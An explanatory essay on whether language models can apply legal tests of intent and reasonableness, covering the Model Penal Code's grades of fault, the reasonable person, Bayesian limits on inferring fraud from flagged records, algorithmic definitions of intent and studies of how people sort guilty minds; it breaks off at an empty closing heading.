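# Can AI systems apply legal standards that depend on intent and reasonableness?

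## What the law means by intent, fault and reasonableness

In much of the law, liability depends on more than what a person did. A court may also have to decide what the person wanted or knew, or whether a careful person would have behaved differently. Such judgments are common in criminal law, contract law and tort law (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs). Researchers now test whether AI systems can make them too. They mainly test large language models, which are trained on text and answer a written prompt by producing likely continuations. To understand these tests, readers need to know the distinctions lawyers draw, some of which are much finer than the everyday idea of doing something "on purpose".

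### The act and the state of mind

For most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both an *actus reus* and a *mens rea*. The *actus reus* is the act, omission or result that the law forbids. The *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that the offence also requires.

Even the physical element of an offence depends partly on the person's mind. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a model statute for US states to copy. Under the Code, liability requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary acts. An omission counts only if the definition of the offence covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act. A driver whose arm jerks the wheel during a sudden seizure has therefore not performed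 a voluntary act, so the question of what the driver intended does not arise.

English law, from which American law descends, at first did not consider a defendant's state of mind, or mens rea. According to Giffin and Lombrozo's *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, early law aimed to compensate victims quickly and so prevent blood feuds, and for that purpose it did not matter whether someone killed a neighbour's sheep by accident or on purpose. State of mind began to matter once courts also punished wrongdoers, and once the church, which held that punishment had to be morally deserved, gained influence in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Scholars still disagree about how far mens rea involves moral blame. Some treat a finding of mens rea as a finding of wrongdoing, while others want it to cover only the defendant's mental state, so that dislike of the defendant's character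 cannot influence it. Self-defence supports the second view, since a person who kills in self-defence kills intentionally and may deserve no blame.

### Four grades of fault, and liability without fault

According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, the Model Penal Code has shaped American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability, meaning how much a person is at fault. Those provisions set out four grades, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

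In a hypothetical case, a car going 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone comes up behind a cyclist, passes too close and knocks the cyclist down, and the cyclist dies. Film of the collision would look the same in every version of the case that follows.

A person acts with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object", as when a driver recognises a hated neighbour on a bicycle and steers to kill him. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain. For example, a driver who is late sees that there is no room to pass a cyclist, feels sure that pushing through will kill him, and pushes through. This driver would have preferred an empty road but still acts with knowledge, because knowledge does not require wanting the result.

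Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where ignoring it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A reckless driver sees a cyclist, realises that the car may well hit him, and drives on anyway to save a few seconds. A negligent person doesn't notice the risk but should have, as when a daydreaming driver fails to notice a cyclist who has been in plain view for several seconds. To be criminal, this failure must also be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, so an ordinary brief lapse may not be enough.

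New Hampshire's legislature, the General Court, wrote the four grades into the state's criminal code in *General Requirements of Culpability*. Their consequences for the driver depend on two other parts of the code, *Homicide* and *Sentences and Limitations*.

| Driver's state of mind | Offence in New Hampshire | Heaviest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | First-degree murder, if the act was deliberate and premeditated | Life without parole, which is also the only sentence |
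| Knowledge | Second-degree murder | Life |
| Recklessness | Manslaughter | 30 years |
| Negligence | Negligent homicide | 7 years |
| No fault required | A "violation", the lowest class of offence | A fine of $1,000 |

In practice, a single row can lead to more than one charge. Recklessness that shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life" raises the offence to second-degree murder. The daydreaming driver might be charged only under the New Hampshire General Court's *Vehicular Assault*, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. The legal guide *New Hampshire's Vehicular Homicide and Manslaughter Laws and Penalties* points out that this offence and negligent homicide have the same definition for drivers, and the prosecutor chooses which to charge.

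The bottom row of the table is strict liability, which applies to an act or result whatever the person's state of mind. Speeding is the usual example. Giffin and Lombrozo note that a driver whose speedometer broke through no fault of her own may still have to pay the ticket. All four drivers above were speeding when they killed the cyclist. Suppose a fifth did the same, but had trusted a broken speedometer and otherwise driven with all the care anyone could expect. The speeding fine would be her entire criminal penalty. One common justification for strict liability is that such offences are wrong only because a statute prohibits them, unlike hitting someone, which is wrong anyway. That does not cover every case. In *Garnett v. State* (1993), a Maryland court ruled that a man with an IQ of 52 had no defence to statutory rape, because the offence required no mens rea.

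The Code's grades of fault apply separately to each element of an offence (the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result), so a person can act purposely as to one element and negligently as to another. A higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't. For example, a courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking can count as knowing that the drugs are there.

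The difference between knowledge and recklessness can add years to a prison sentence. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), reproduced by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court ruled that Borden's conviction for reckless assault did not count as a "violent felony" under a federal statute. Three convictions for violent felonies turn the ten-year maximum for illegal gun possession into a fifteen-year minimum. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, took her definitions from the Model Penal Code, as The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* reports. She reasoned that a driver who aims his car at a neighbour he reviles directs force *against* a person, as does one who sees a pedestrian in his path while fleeing a crime and keeps driving, but that someone who recklessly runs a stop sign does not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, described a man who drives at 80 miles per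 hour through a neighbourhood and paralyses a child, and thought it mystifying to say that he had used no force against her.

Ordinary people have trouble seeing this line. Shen (2020), in *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Enduring Mysteries of Mens Rea*, presented experiments with vignettes, short written cases whose details researchers vary to see what changes people's judgments. In one, Emily's firework bursts Ryan's eardrum. Depending on the version, she wanted to injure him, was practically certain that she would, realised there was some risk, overlooked the risk, or set the firework off carefully and saw a gust of wind carry it towards him. Participants who had to sort such cases into the Code's four grades and a blameless category correctly sorted 78% of the purposeful cases and 88% of the blameless ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 40% of the reckless and 48% of the negligent ones.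 They labelled reckless cases "knowing" (42%) slightly more often than "reckless".

Wording was part of the problem. After the researchers revised the scenarios and definitions, correct answers for one of the phrases that signalled recklessness rose from 42% to 70%. Still, jurors don't reliably distinguish reckless killings from knowing ones, and the sentences differ greatly. In Colorado, according to Shen, a reckless killing brings anything from probation to six years, while a knowing one brings sixteen to forty-eight years. An AI system that agrees with lay people about recklessness may therefore still get the law wrong.

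### The reasonable person

Purpose and knowledge are subjective tests because they depend on what the particular person wanted or believed. Negligence is an objective test that compares the person with an imagined careful person, known as the reasonable person. Recklessness combines the two. The person must have been aware of the risk, but how bad it was to ignore that risk depends on a comparison with other people's conduct.

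Subjective and objective tests treat mistakes differently. Suppose the driver honestly but foolishly believed that the cyclist had already turned off the road. Under a subjective test, that belief is a complete defense, however foolish, because a driver who thinks the cyclist has gone cannot knowingly run them down. Under an objective test, it helps only if a reasonable person could have made the same mistake. Many legal rules require a "reasonable belief", which the Code defines as a belief that the person was not reckless or negligent in holding.

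Outside criminal law, the reasonable person standard is used most in tort, where an injured person sues for compensation and the departure from reasonable care need not be gross. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, uses *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, to show how little a defendant's own limits matter. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land and kept it badly, despite repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and it burned down Vaughan's cottages. Menlove argued that he had done his best, but the court held him liable because his best fell short of the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence".

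Courts adjust the standard for some people. They compare a child with a reasonable child of that age and a blind person with a reasonable blind person, and they expect a doctor to show a doctor's skill. But they generally make no allowance for cognitive disability. In 1996 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a teenage girl who functioned at the level of a preschooler to the same standard as everybody else.

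In contract law, courts use the reasonable person standard to decide how a listener could have understood a speaker's words. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a 1907 case in which an employee named Embry threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him to "go ahead, you're all right", and later said that he had never meant to renew. The court held the company to the renewal regardless of what the president had privately intended, because a reasonable person in Embry's place could have taken the words as a promise.

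None of this settles how much care is reasonable. The best-known attempt at an exact answer comes from Learned Hand, a US federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Say a shopkeeper could light a dark staircase for $80. Without the lamp there is a 1% chance of a fall that would cost the victim $10,000. Then P × L = 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. The lamp costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent, and leaving it out is negligent. At $120 it would not be. The sum assumes that the lamp removes the whole risk. If it only halved the chance of a fall it would save $50 on average, and the shopkeeper could decline to spend the $80.

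There is an old dispute about whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do. Hand's formula fits the second meaning. If nine shops in ten leave such staircases dark, all nine are negligent under the formula, even though the shopkeeper has done nothing wrong by the standard of usual practice.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge and scholar, supported the appeal to practice when he spoke of "a certain average of conduct", and Jaeger notes that most model jury instructions still connect reasonableness to ordinariness in some way. But ordinary people do careless things. Rane observes that the average person may occasionally text while driving, which the reasonable person does not do. Jaeger describes an intermediate version, in which the reasonable person behaves as *above-average* members of the community do, and other scholars defend a standard that combines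 statistical and moral considerations. Academic writers have tended to favour the economic reading, whereas the lay participants in Jaeger's experiments went by what other people do. The correct answers in any test of an AI system on reasonableness therefore depend on a choice between readings that lawyers have not made.

### Rules and standards

"Reasonable care" is a standard, a legal test that leaves its application to judgment after the event. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, a test whose conditions are fixed in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards, when someone judges a particular case. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) keeps this definition, and both papers centre the comparison on the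 cost of information.

A rule such as a speed limit is expensive to write, because somebody must work out in advance which speed is safe on each road. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" is cheap to write but expensive to apply, because drivers, lawyers and courts must work out the answer afresh each time. If a rule cost $100,000 to draft and $10 per case to apply, and a standard cost $1,000 to draft and $500 per case to apply, the rule would be cheaper overall after a little over 200 cases. This is why the law tends to use rules for frequent conduct, like driving, and standards for rare or varied conduct.

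The drawback of a rule is that it fits some cases badly. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour penalizes a driver doing 50 on a dry, empty road but not one doing 44 in fog. Legislatures sometimes combine a rule with a standard. The New Hampshire General Court's *Drivers to Exercise Due Care When Approaching Bicycle* sets a standard by requiring drivers to leave a "reasonable and prudent distance". It then presumes that three feet is enough at up to 30 miles per hour, with one more foot for every 10 miles per hour above that. A driver who leaves four feet at 50 miles per hour, when the presumption requires five, loses its benefit but can still argue that four was reasonable in the circumstances. Even a rule with a number in it can lead to disputes, because it may be unclear whether its general words apply in some cases. Legal philosophers call this open texture.

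### Who decides, and how sure they must be

In a jury trial, the judge states the law and the jury finds the facts, including what the defendant knew or intended. The jury also decides whether someone took reasonable care if reasonable minds could differ. Without a jury, the judge does both. Whoever finds the facts must nearly always infer the defendant's state of mind from conduct and circumstances. Defendants may testify about what they were thinking, but, as Giffin and Lombrozo remark, judges and jurors need not believe them.

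How sure the decision-maker must be depends on the kind of case. To convict someone of a crime, the judge or jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a threshold that courts generally decline to express as a percentage. Most civil cases require only proof on the balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the United States), which means more likely than not. One jury could therefore acquit the daydreaming driver of negligent homicide, and another could order the same driver to compensate the cyclist's family on the same evidence. Both thresholds can also apply in one hearing. New Hampshire's code still contains its procedure for death sentences, although since 2019 its penalty for capital murder has been life without parole. Under that procedure, the state had to prove aggravating factors beyond reasonable doubt, while the defendant had to prove mitigating factors only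 by a preponderance.

### How researchers put these questions to a language model

To get a language model's verdict on the driver, an experimenter writes a prompt. It usually contains a vignette, sometimes the legal definition to apply, and a question with a fixed form of answer, such as guilty or not guilty, one of the four grades, or a number on a scale. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word; software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so researchers often submit it many times and report the share of each answer. If 70 of 100 runs produce "guilty", the resulting 70% describes the variation in one model's output and is no substitute for a poll of a hundred jurors. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something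 other than the most likely word, and at zero the answers become nearly repeatable. The verdict can also change depending on whether the model produces reasoning before its answer. Experimenters may ask for only a verdict or for the reasoning first, and many newer models reason at length without being asked. A score based on verdicts given without reasoning may therefore not hold once the model reasons first.

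## Why detecting an act does not establish intent

The vignettes in such experiments usually state what the driver saw and wanted. A court or benefits office starts with much less, perhaps a camera image, a payment log or a message. Software can often establish from such a record that a forbidden act or result occurred. This is act detection, and it does not establish fault. To establish fault, somebody has to infer what was in the person's mind, usually from evidence outside the record.

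### From a record to a finding of fault

A benefits claimant enters zero for her earnings on a form, but her employer's payroll file shows wages for the same month. A computer can find this mismatch in a fraction of a second, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that the form is wrong. An official first has to rule out that the payroll file mixes up two people or gives the wrong month. The official must then check that the benefit rules count those wages as earnings and that the claimant filled in the form herself, before considering her state of mind. She may have forgotten the payment, thought that a few hours' casual work didn't count, or left it out to get more money. The form and the payroll file would look the same in all three cases.

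Even the early steps can require information that a log lacks. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two AI agents at one firm. One is permitted to read confidential files about a deal, and the other is permitted to send messages to the trading desk. The firm has breached its information barrier only if a message drew on the files, but a bare log of actions records only the read and the send, not where the message's content came from. Janssen argues that a log can raise a suspicion but cannot support a legal finding unless it also records the legal category of each event and the relevant relation between events. The argument rests on constructed cases, and Janssen has planned a test with expert panels but reports no results. Establishing intent requires still more information, because none of these questions concerns anyone's state of mind.

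How much the government must prove beyond the act itself depends on the offence. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four US states, publishes model jury instructions with a commentary, current to May 2026. According to the commentary, convicting someone of food stamp fraud requires proof that he knew the law did not authorise him to have the stamps. Convicting someone of possessing contraband cigarettes requires proof that he knew what the objects were, but not that he knew tax was owed on them. Finding the items in a search therefore leaves much more to prove in the food stamp case, although both statutes use the word "knowingly".

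### The evidence courts use

Because nobody can read another person's mind, the Sixth Circuit's instructions let jurors consider a defendant's words and conduct, along with the natural and probable results of his acts. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Intention*, a suggested direction to juries in New South Wales, takes a similar approach. If someone deliberately hits another person on the head with a hammer, jurors can readily conclude that he meant to cause serious injury. But the judge must not tell them that the law presumes people intend the natural consequences of their acts, because jurors have to find what this accused person intended. Software that treated every harmful result as proof of intent would be applying the forbidden presumption.

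Planning and preparation can distinguish cases in which the act is the same. Possessing cocaine to use it looks the same as possessing it to sell it, so prosecutors point to large quantities and cash as signs of intent to sell. These signs are not conclusive. In *United States v. Monger* (1999), investigators found large amounts of both, but the Sixth Circuit ordered a new trial because the jury should have had the option of convicting for simple possession.

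Warnings matter because they change what a person is likely to have known. If the benefits office wrote to the claimant in March to say that casual wages count, it is harder to believe her when she says in June that she didn't realise. If she threw the letter away unopened because she suspected what it said, jurors may find that she knew, as they may with the courier who avoids looking into the suitcase. Under the Sixth Circuit's instructions, carelessness or foolishness is not enough to prove knowledge.

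A suspect's explanation, or failure to give one, can also be evidence of intent. In England, a judge may let the jury draw a conclusion against a defendant who relies at trial on a fact he did not mention under questioning. The defendant in *R v Leslie*, a murder case, argued that his intent was not a "fact" in this sense. Andrew Smith reports in the *New Law Journal* that the court disagreed, holding that a state of mind is "a fact just as much as any action or inaction".

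The staff handbook of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) similarly distinguishes suspicion from proof. "Badges" of fraud are signs that prompt staff to look further. To substantiate fraud, staff must establish affirmative acts, meaning things the taxpayer did to deceive.

### How strong the evidence must be

An example with invented numbers shows how much this further evidence has to establish. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 10,000 contain a wrong statement, and 1,000 of those wrong statements are deliberate. A detector flags 95% of the claims that contain a wrong statement, whether deliberate or not, and 1% of the claims that don't.

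| Type of claim | Claims | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 1,000 | 950 |
| Wrong by honest error | 9,000 | 8,550 |
| Clean | 90,000 | 900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,400 |

Of the detector's 10,400 flags, 9,500 (91%) are on claims that do contain a wrong statement, but only 950 (9%) are on fraudulent claims. An agency that treated every flag as a finding of fraud, as some real agencies have done, would wrongly accuse 9,450 people.

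A better detector would hardly help. Even one that caught every wrong statement and never flagged an accurate claim would raise 10,000 flags, and only 1,000 of them, or 10%, would involve fraud. The other 9,000 would be honest mistakes, which the detector can't tell from fraud because it has no information about whether a wrong statement was deliberate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the strength of evidence needed:

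odds of fraud after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there was fraud ÷ probability of the evidence if there was not)

Before any further evidence, the odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent are 950 to 9,450, or about 1 to 9.95. Reaching even odds requires evidence that is about 10 times as likely under fraud as under honest error or a false alarm. Reaching a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, requires evidence that is about 90 times as likely (9 × 9.95). If officials first remove the 900 false alarms, the odds improve only to 1 to 9, and the evidence must still be 9 times as likely under fraud to reach even odds and 81 times as likely to reach 90%.

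A probability above 50% meets the ordinary civil standard of proof. US law sets a higher standard for civil tax fraud, "clear and convincing" evidence, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka explains. A criminal conviction requires still stronger proof. At 99% probability, the ratio in this example would be about 985.

Motive is weak evidence of fraud here. Suppose 60% of the fraudulent claimants are in debt, but so are 40% of the others. Debt is then 1.5 times as likely among fraudulent claimants, so learning of it raises the probability of fraud from 9% to 13%. Concealment is much stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of the fraudulent claimants had their wages paid into a relative's account, against 1% of the others. That is 30 times as likely among fraudulent claimants, so it raises the probability to 75%. Another piece of evidence, three times as likely among fraudulent claimants, would then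 raise it to 90% if the two were independent. Often they aren't, because people who hide their wages probably also lie about them when asked. And 70% of the fraudulent claimants never used a relative's account, so this evidence cannot identify them. A reminder letter sent to every claimant does not change the odds, although it may help to show that someone was careless.

Counting such signs without weighing them can mislead. The IRS's *Action on Decision* (2011) objected to how the US Tax Court had handled the case of a couple whose shop contained illegal gambling machines. The husband had admitted dealing in cash, destroying records and concealing income in one of the years at issue. The court gave eleven badges of fraud equal weight, found only four of them proven and concluded that the IRS had not established fraud. Bayes' rule supports the objection to equal weighting, because a sign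 that is 30 times more likely under fraud should count for far more than one that is 1.5 times more likely.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that one wrong statement in ten is deliberate. British figures suggest a much higher share. The *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office (NAO), covers the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits. It puts overpayments in 2025–26 at £6.8 billion for fraud, £2.0 billion for claimants' errors and £1.1 billion for officials' errors. Fraud thus makes up 77% of the money lost through claimants. That is a share of money rather than of claims, but if 77% of the wrong statements in the example were deliberate, 70% of the flags would fall on fraud. Evidence about four times more likely under fraud than otherwise would then be enough to raise the probability of fraud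 to 90%.

However, the DWP counts a case as "fraud" in these figures when it suspects fraudulent intent and believes the claimant should reasonably be expected to understand how the missing information affected their entitlement. The DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* bases its estimates on a sample of claims that a specialist team checks. The British base rate therefore already includes officials' inferences about intent, and software trained on their labels would learn to predict whom officials suspect.

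### Definitions of intent that a computer could apply

Even if a machine could work out intent from an exact definition, courts rarely supply one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that common-law countries have often left intent undefined and relied on jurors to share an everyday idea of it. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) drew on mostly English case law to write definitions for judging software such as trading programs, though the definitions can apply equally to people.

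Under Ashton's definition, an agent *directly intends* a result by an action if four conditions hold:

1. The agent could have acted differently.
2. The agent could observe or infer the result.
3. By the agent's own estimate, the action could cause the result, even if the chance was small.
4. The agent aimed at the result, or had alternatives that it estimated were less likely to cause it.

Direct intent also covers any step necessary to reach the goal. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

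*Oblique intent* covers side effects, and roughly matches "knowledge" in the Model Penal Code. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends something else and is almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action itself or if the action achieves its intended result. The second condition covers unreliable plans. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a 10% chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, but he is almost certain they will die if the plane explodes as he intends, so he obliquely intends their deaths. This is true even if the bomb turns out to be a dud, because intent depends on what he believed when he acted.

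The second half of the fourth condition is the weak point. Ashton defends it as a description of what courts do when they conclude that someone who aimed a loaded gun at a person's head and fired meant harm. Read literally, though, it also covers a reckless driver who sees a cyclist, squeezes past to save a few seconds, and kills him. Because the driver could have waited and knew that waiting was less likely to kill, he would count as directly intending the death, and the difference between murder and manslaughter would disappear.

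A rival definition avoids this fault but has the opposite one. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Ward and colleagues count a result as intended if guaranteeing it anyway would make some alternative just as attractive to the agent. By this test, the reckless driver does not intend the cyclist's death, because he would squeeze past whether or not it was guaranteed. But the bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths either, because he would still plant the bomb if their deaths were certain and the insurance payment was not. The law can treat those deaths as murder. Ashton makes the same objection to earlier definitions of this type.

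Applying any of these definitions requires information about the agent's aims, beliefs and alternatives. Direct intent requires identifying a result the agent aimed at, or at least a comparison with the alternatives it recognised. For oblique intent, it can be enough to know that the agent had some other aim, but the agent must have been nearly certain that the side effect would occur. The payroll match provides none of this information. An official can see that the claimant could have entered her wages, but not whether she realised that she should.

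Ashton expects courts to establish intent more easily for algorithms than for people, because experts can inspect an algorithm. That is plausible for a program that stores its goals and predictions explicitly. But *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that machine-learned agents contain no explicit intentions, and Ashton concedes that some of them choose actions without predicting the results.

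### Measuring what a company knew

Companies raise the problem in another form, since the relevant facts may sit in thousands of files that no employee has read. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it can find something out. Each search procedure gets a score:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

T is the time the search takes, τ is a reference time for the context, and ε is the error rate. With a reference time of 10 seconds, a search that takes 2.5 seconds and errs 5% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The company counts as able to know a fact if the score of its best procedure passes a threshold, which Perrier sets at 0.7 in trials. The legal categories then follow from what the company did with its procedures.

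| Legal category | Perrier's test |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a procedure that passes a high threshold |
| Constructive knowledge (it ought to have known) | A good enough procedure was available, but the company did not run it |
| Wilful blindness | The company deliberately avoided a cheap and nearly certain check |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a system despite evidence that it was unreliable, or without testing it |
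| Negligence | The company failed to maintain the capacity to find out legally important facts |

Perrier tried the scheme on two imaginary firms with 62 invented documents. One firm searched by keyword. The other searched by meaning and had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, check the results. The second firm answered all four questions, while the first failed on two because the incriminating documents used euphemisms. On the other two, the first firm found the right documents without error, but it took about six seconds and scored roughly 0.63. That score was below the 0.7 threshold, so under the scheme the firm did not count as knowing facts it had correctly looked up.

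The scores have a deeper limit than their thresholds, which could be changed. They measure what a company could have found out, but wilful blindness and recklessness also require that somebody chose to ignore it. In one of Perrier's examples, a manager tells compliance staff to run no new checks until the next audit. That instruction proves the choice, and a court would have to interpret it much like any other message.

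### Experiments that supply the facts

Most experiments on language models tell the model what each person knew or intended. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a vignette in which a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings. The general is "unaware" that workers are cleaning inside one of them, but the platoon leader "knows" and picks that building. The model rates how responsible and how blameworthy each person is. In a real inquiry, the platoon leader's knowledge would probably be the main point in dispute, but the vignette states it as fact.

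Studies of models as judges and jurors make similar simplifications. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied only how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) prompts models for a decision "based on the facts below". *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), a study of simulated juries, replaces testimony and cross-examination with a speech by the defendant.

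This is a reasonable way to isolate one step, and psychologists do the same with human participants. It tests whether a model can apply the concept of knowledge once told who knew what. A model that scores well may still be unable to work out who knew what from a case file.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict rulings without agreed facts. For 657 Chinese civil cases, models predicted whether the court would grant each of the plaintiff's claims in full, in part or not at all. Given the facts as the judge had found them, GPT-4o was right 55.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.4%. Given only the claims and the parties' evidence, they scored 50.7% and 50.8%. In one case, a landlord and a restaurant disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out, and their documents pointed to different dates.

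Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long surpassed them. The cases were mainly disputes over money, property and injuries, so the drop of five or six points does not measure how well models infer intent. The drop may also understate how hard it is to find facts, because the researchers took the evidence from written judgments, where a judge had already sorted and described it.

### Human judges infer minds too

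Judges and jurors can't see into minds, as the Sixth Circuit's jury instructions acknowledge, so they infer intent from outward signs. A model could therefore find intent without access to a person's thoughts if it received the same signs and weighed them as well as a jury does.

A jury can hear witnesses and the defendant's explanation, and it must acquit if the prosecution brings too little evidence of intent. A system that has only a flag, raised by comparing a claimant's form with a payroll file, has no such testimony to consider. If a language model used only those two records to write a persuasive account of why the claimant lied, it would add no evidence.

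Ashton remarks that humans share a great deal of unspoken knowledge about what other humans notice and understand, which helps them judge what a defendant must have known. Models may have learned much of this knowledge from text. But it can mislead both models and jurors by suggesting what a typical person would have intended, when the question is what the defendant intended.

Nobody knows how often human judges get intent right, because there is seldom an independent record of what the defendant was thinking. Liu and colleagues mark a prediction as wrong when it differs from the court's decision, but the court may have been mistaken. A vignette avoids this problem because its author decides what each character knew.

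## How well language models judge intention, knowledge and blame

People often give a character's mental state the wrong legal label, even when the vignette states what the character knew. Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, so people's error rate is the natural baseline for them.

### How well people sort guilty minds

In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues found that people correctly sorted only 40% of reckless cases. They wrote thirty stories about a man called John, each three sentences long and in five versions. The versions differed only in the second sentence, which described what John wanted, knew or overlooked. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he knows there is a substantial risk that someone will hit the planks, but leaves them there because he wants to get on with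 his carpentry.

The 201 participants could see the legal definitions while sorting. They scored above the 20% expected from guessing on recklessness, so they understood something about it, but not enough to apply it reliably. Nine criminal law professors sorted all 150 versions and got 84% right. Trained readers could therefore usually draw the distinctions from the stories, which makes 84% a fairer target for a legal tool than the lay scores.

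Other participants rated how much John deserved punishment, from 0 to 9. They punished purposeful acts most, negligent acts much less and blameless accidents least, as the Model Penal Code assumes. They did not consistently distinguish knowing acts from reckless ones. Their ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those they punished the reckless act more. Showing participants the definitions hardly changed this.

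People may punish knowing and reckless harm alike because they can't tell them apart, or because they don't think the difference matters. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Language of Mens Rea* by changing the wording. The original definition of recklessness included the phrase "consciously disregards" a risk, and many of the reckless stories added that the character chose to go ahead anyway. The knowing stories had no such phrase, which could have made recklessness seem more deliberate than knowledge. When the phrases about choice were removed and the signals of risk toned down, people recognised recklessness more often, but their moral intuitions didn't change and they still punished the two alike. A model that learned to imitate people's punishments would therefore learn little about the difference between knowledge and recklessness.

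Older studies disagree. In 1992, researchers at the University of Washington found that purpose and negligence were the only mental states students could reliably tell apart. At about the same time, Paul Robinson and John Darley found that people assigned more liability for knowing offences than for reckless ones. Ginther and colleagues think differences in participants and design may explain the disagreement, since some earlier studies showed people the same story several times with only the state of mind changed.

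### When people have to infer what someone knew

Jurors never read a sentence stating what the defendant was thinking. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) therefore removed that sentence and described only the circumstances. Its nine stories concerned facts John might or might not have known, such as whether a customer was under age or goods were stolen. The study left out purpose, which rarely applies to such facts.

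In the drug story, border officers find cocaine in John's car. The evidence about his state of mind comes in four strengths:

- John opens the bag, looks at the drugs and puts the bag in the boot.
- An uncle who mixes with drug dealers pays John $100 to carry a bag across the border, and says with a wink that it is "just coffee".
- The uncle hands him a gift-wrapped package and calls it a birthday present for a friend.
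- John avoids the uncle, who breaks into the car at night and hides the cocaine.

Across all nine stories, participants chose these labels:

| Evidence in the story | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear knowledge | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Strong grounds for suspicion | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Weak grounds for suspicion | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| Reasonable precautions | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

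In the middle rows, an answer that differs from the researchers' is not always an error. The researchers considered recklessness the best fit for strong suspicion, but accepted that a sensible reader could infer knowledge from the wink or think John merely careless. The third row, where the grounds for suspicion were weak, is more worrying because 36% of participants chose a more blameworthy grade than negligence and only 11% chose a less blameworthy one.

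*The misjudgment of criminal responsibility* (2018) reports a larger error in the same direction. Mock jurors attributed purpose to defendants in a surprisingly high percentage of cases, even where legal experts saw only recklessness or negligence. The researchers had expected this because they thought people generally assume that others control what they do, and so see harmful acts as intended. This error is worse than confusing two neighbouring grades, and for the drivers in New Hampshire it could mean a conviction for murder instead of manslaughter or negligent homicide.

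Ginther and colleagues then asked participants for verdicts under a statute that mentioned no state of mind, and added a sentence to most of the stories to make John's thoughts clearer. Fewer than half would convict John when he was negligent, but 82% would convict him when he was reckless and 88% when he acted knowingly. Next, the researchers put the word "knowingly" into the statute in bold type, with a definition underneath. A reckless John should now have been acquitted, but the conviction rate was still 81%.

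A follow-up partly explained this result. Only 18% of participants said that the reckless John *knew* the fact in question when they had no verdict to give, compared with 33% when they had just applied a statute that required knowledge. Some people seem to have adjusted their view of what he knew to fit the verdict they wanted. But if convictions stayed near 81%, nearly half of all participants convicted him without believing that he had the knowledge the statute required.

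Real juries may do better. The participants received no instruction about reasonable doubt, and the researchers expect that such an instruction would have changed the results noticeably. The Code's rule on awareness of a high probability also makes some of these convictions defensible, although John thought only that there was "a good chance" or that it was "quite possible". Still, the experiment shows that a legal definition can have almost no effect on the answer, even when it is printed in bold.

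### How closely models match expert judgments

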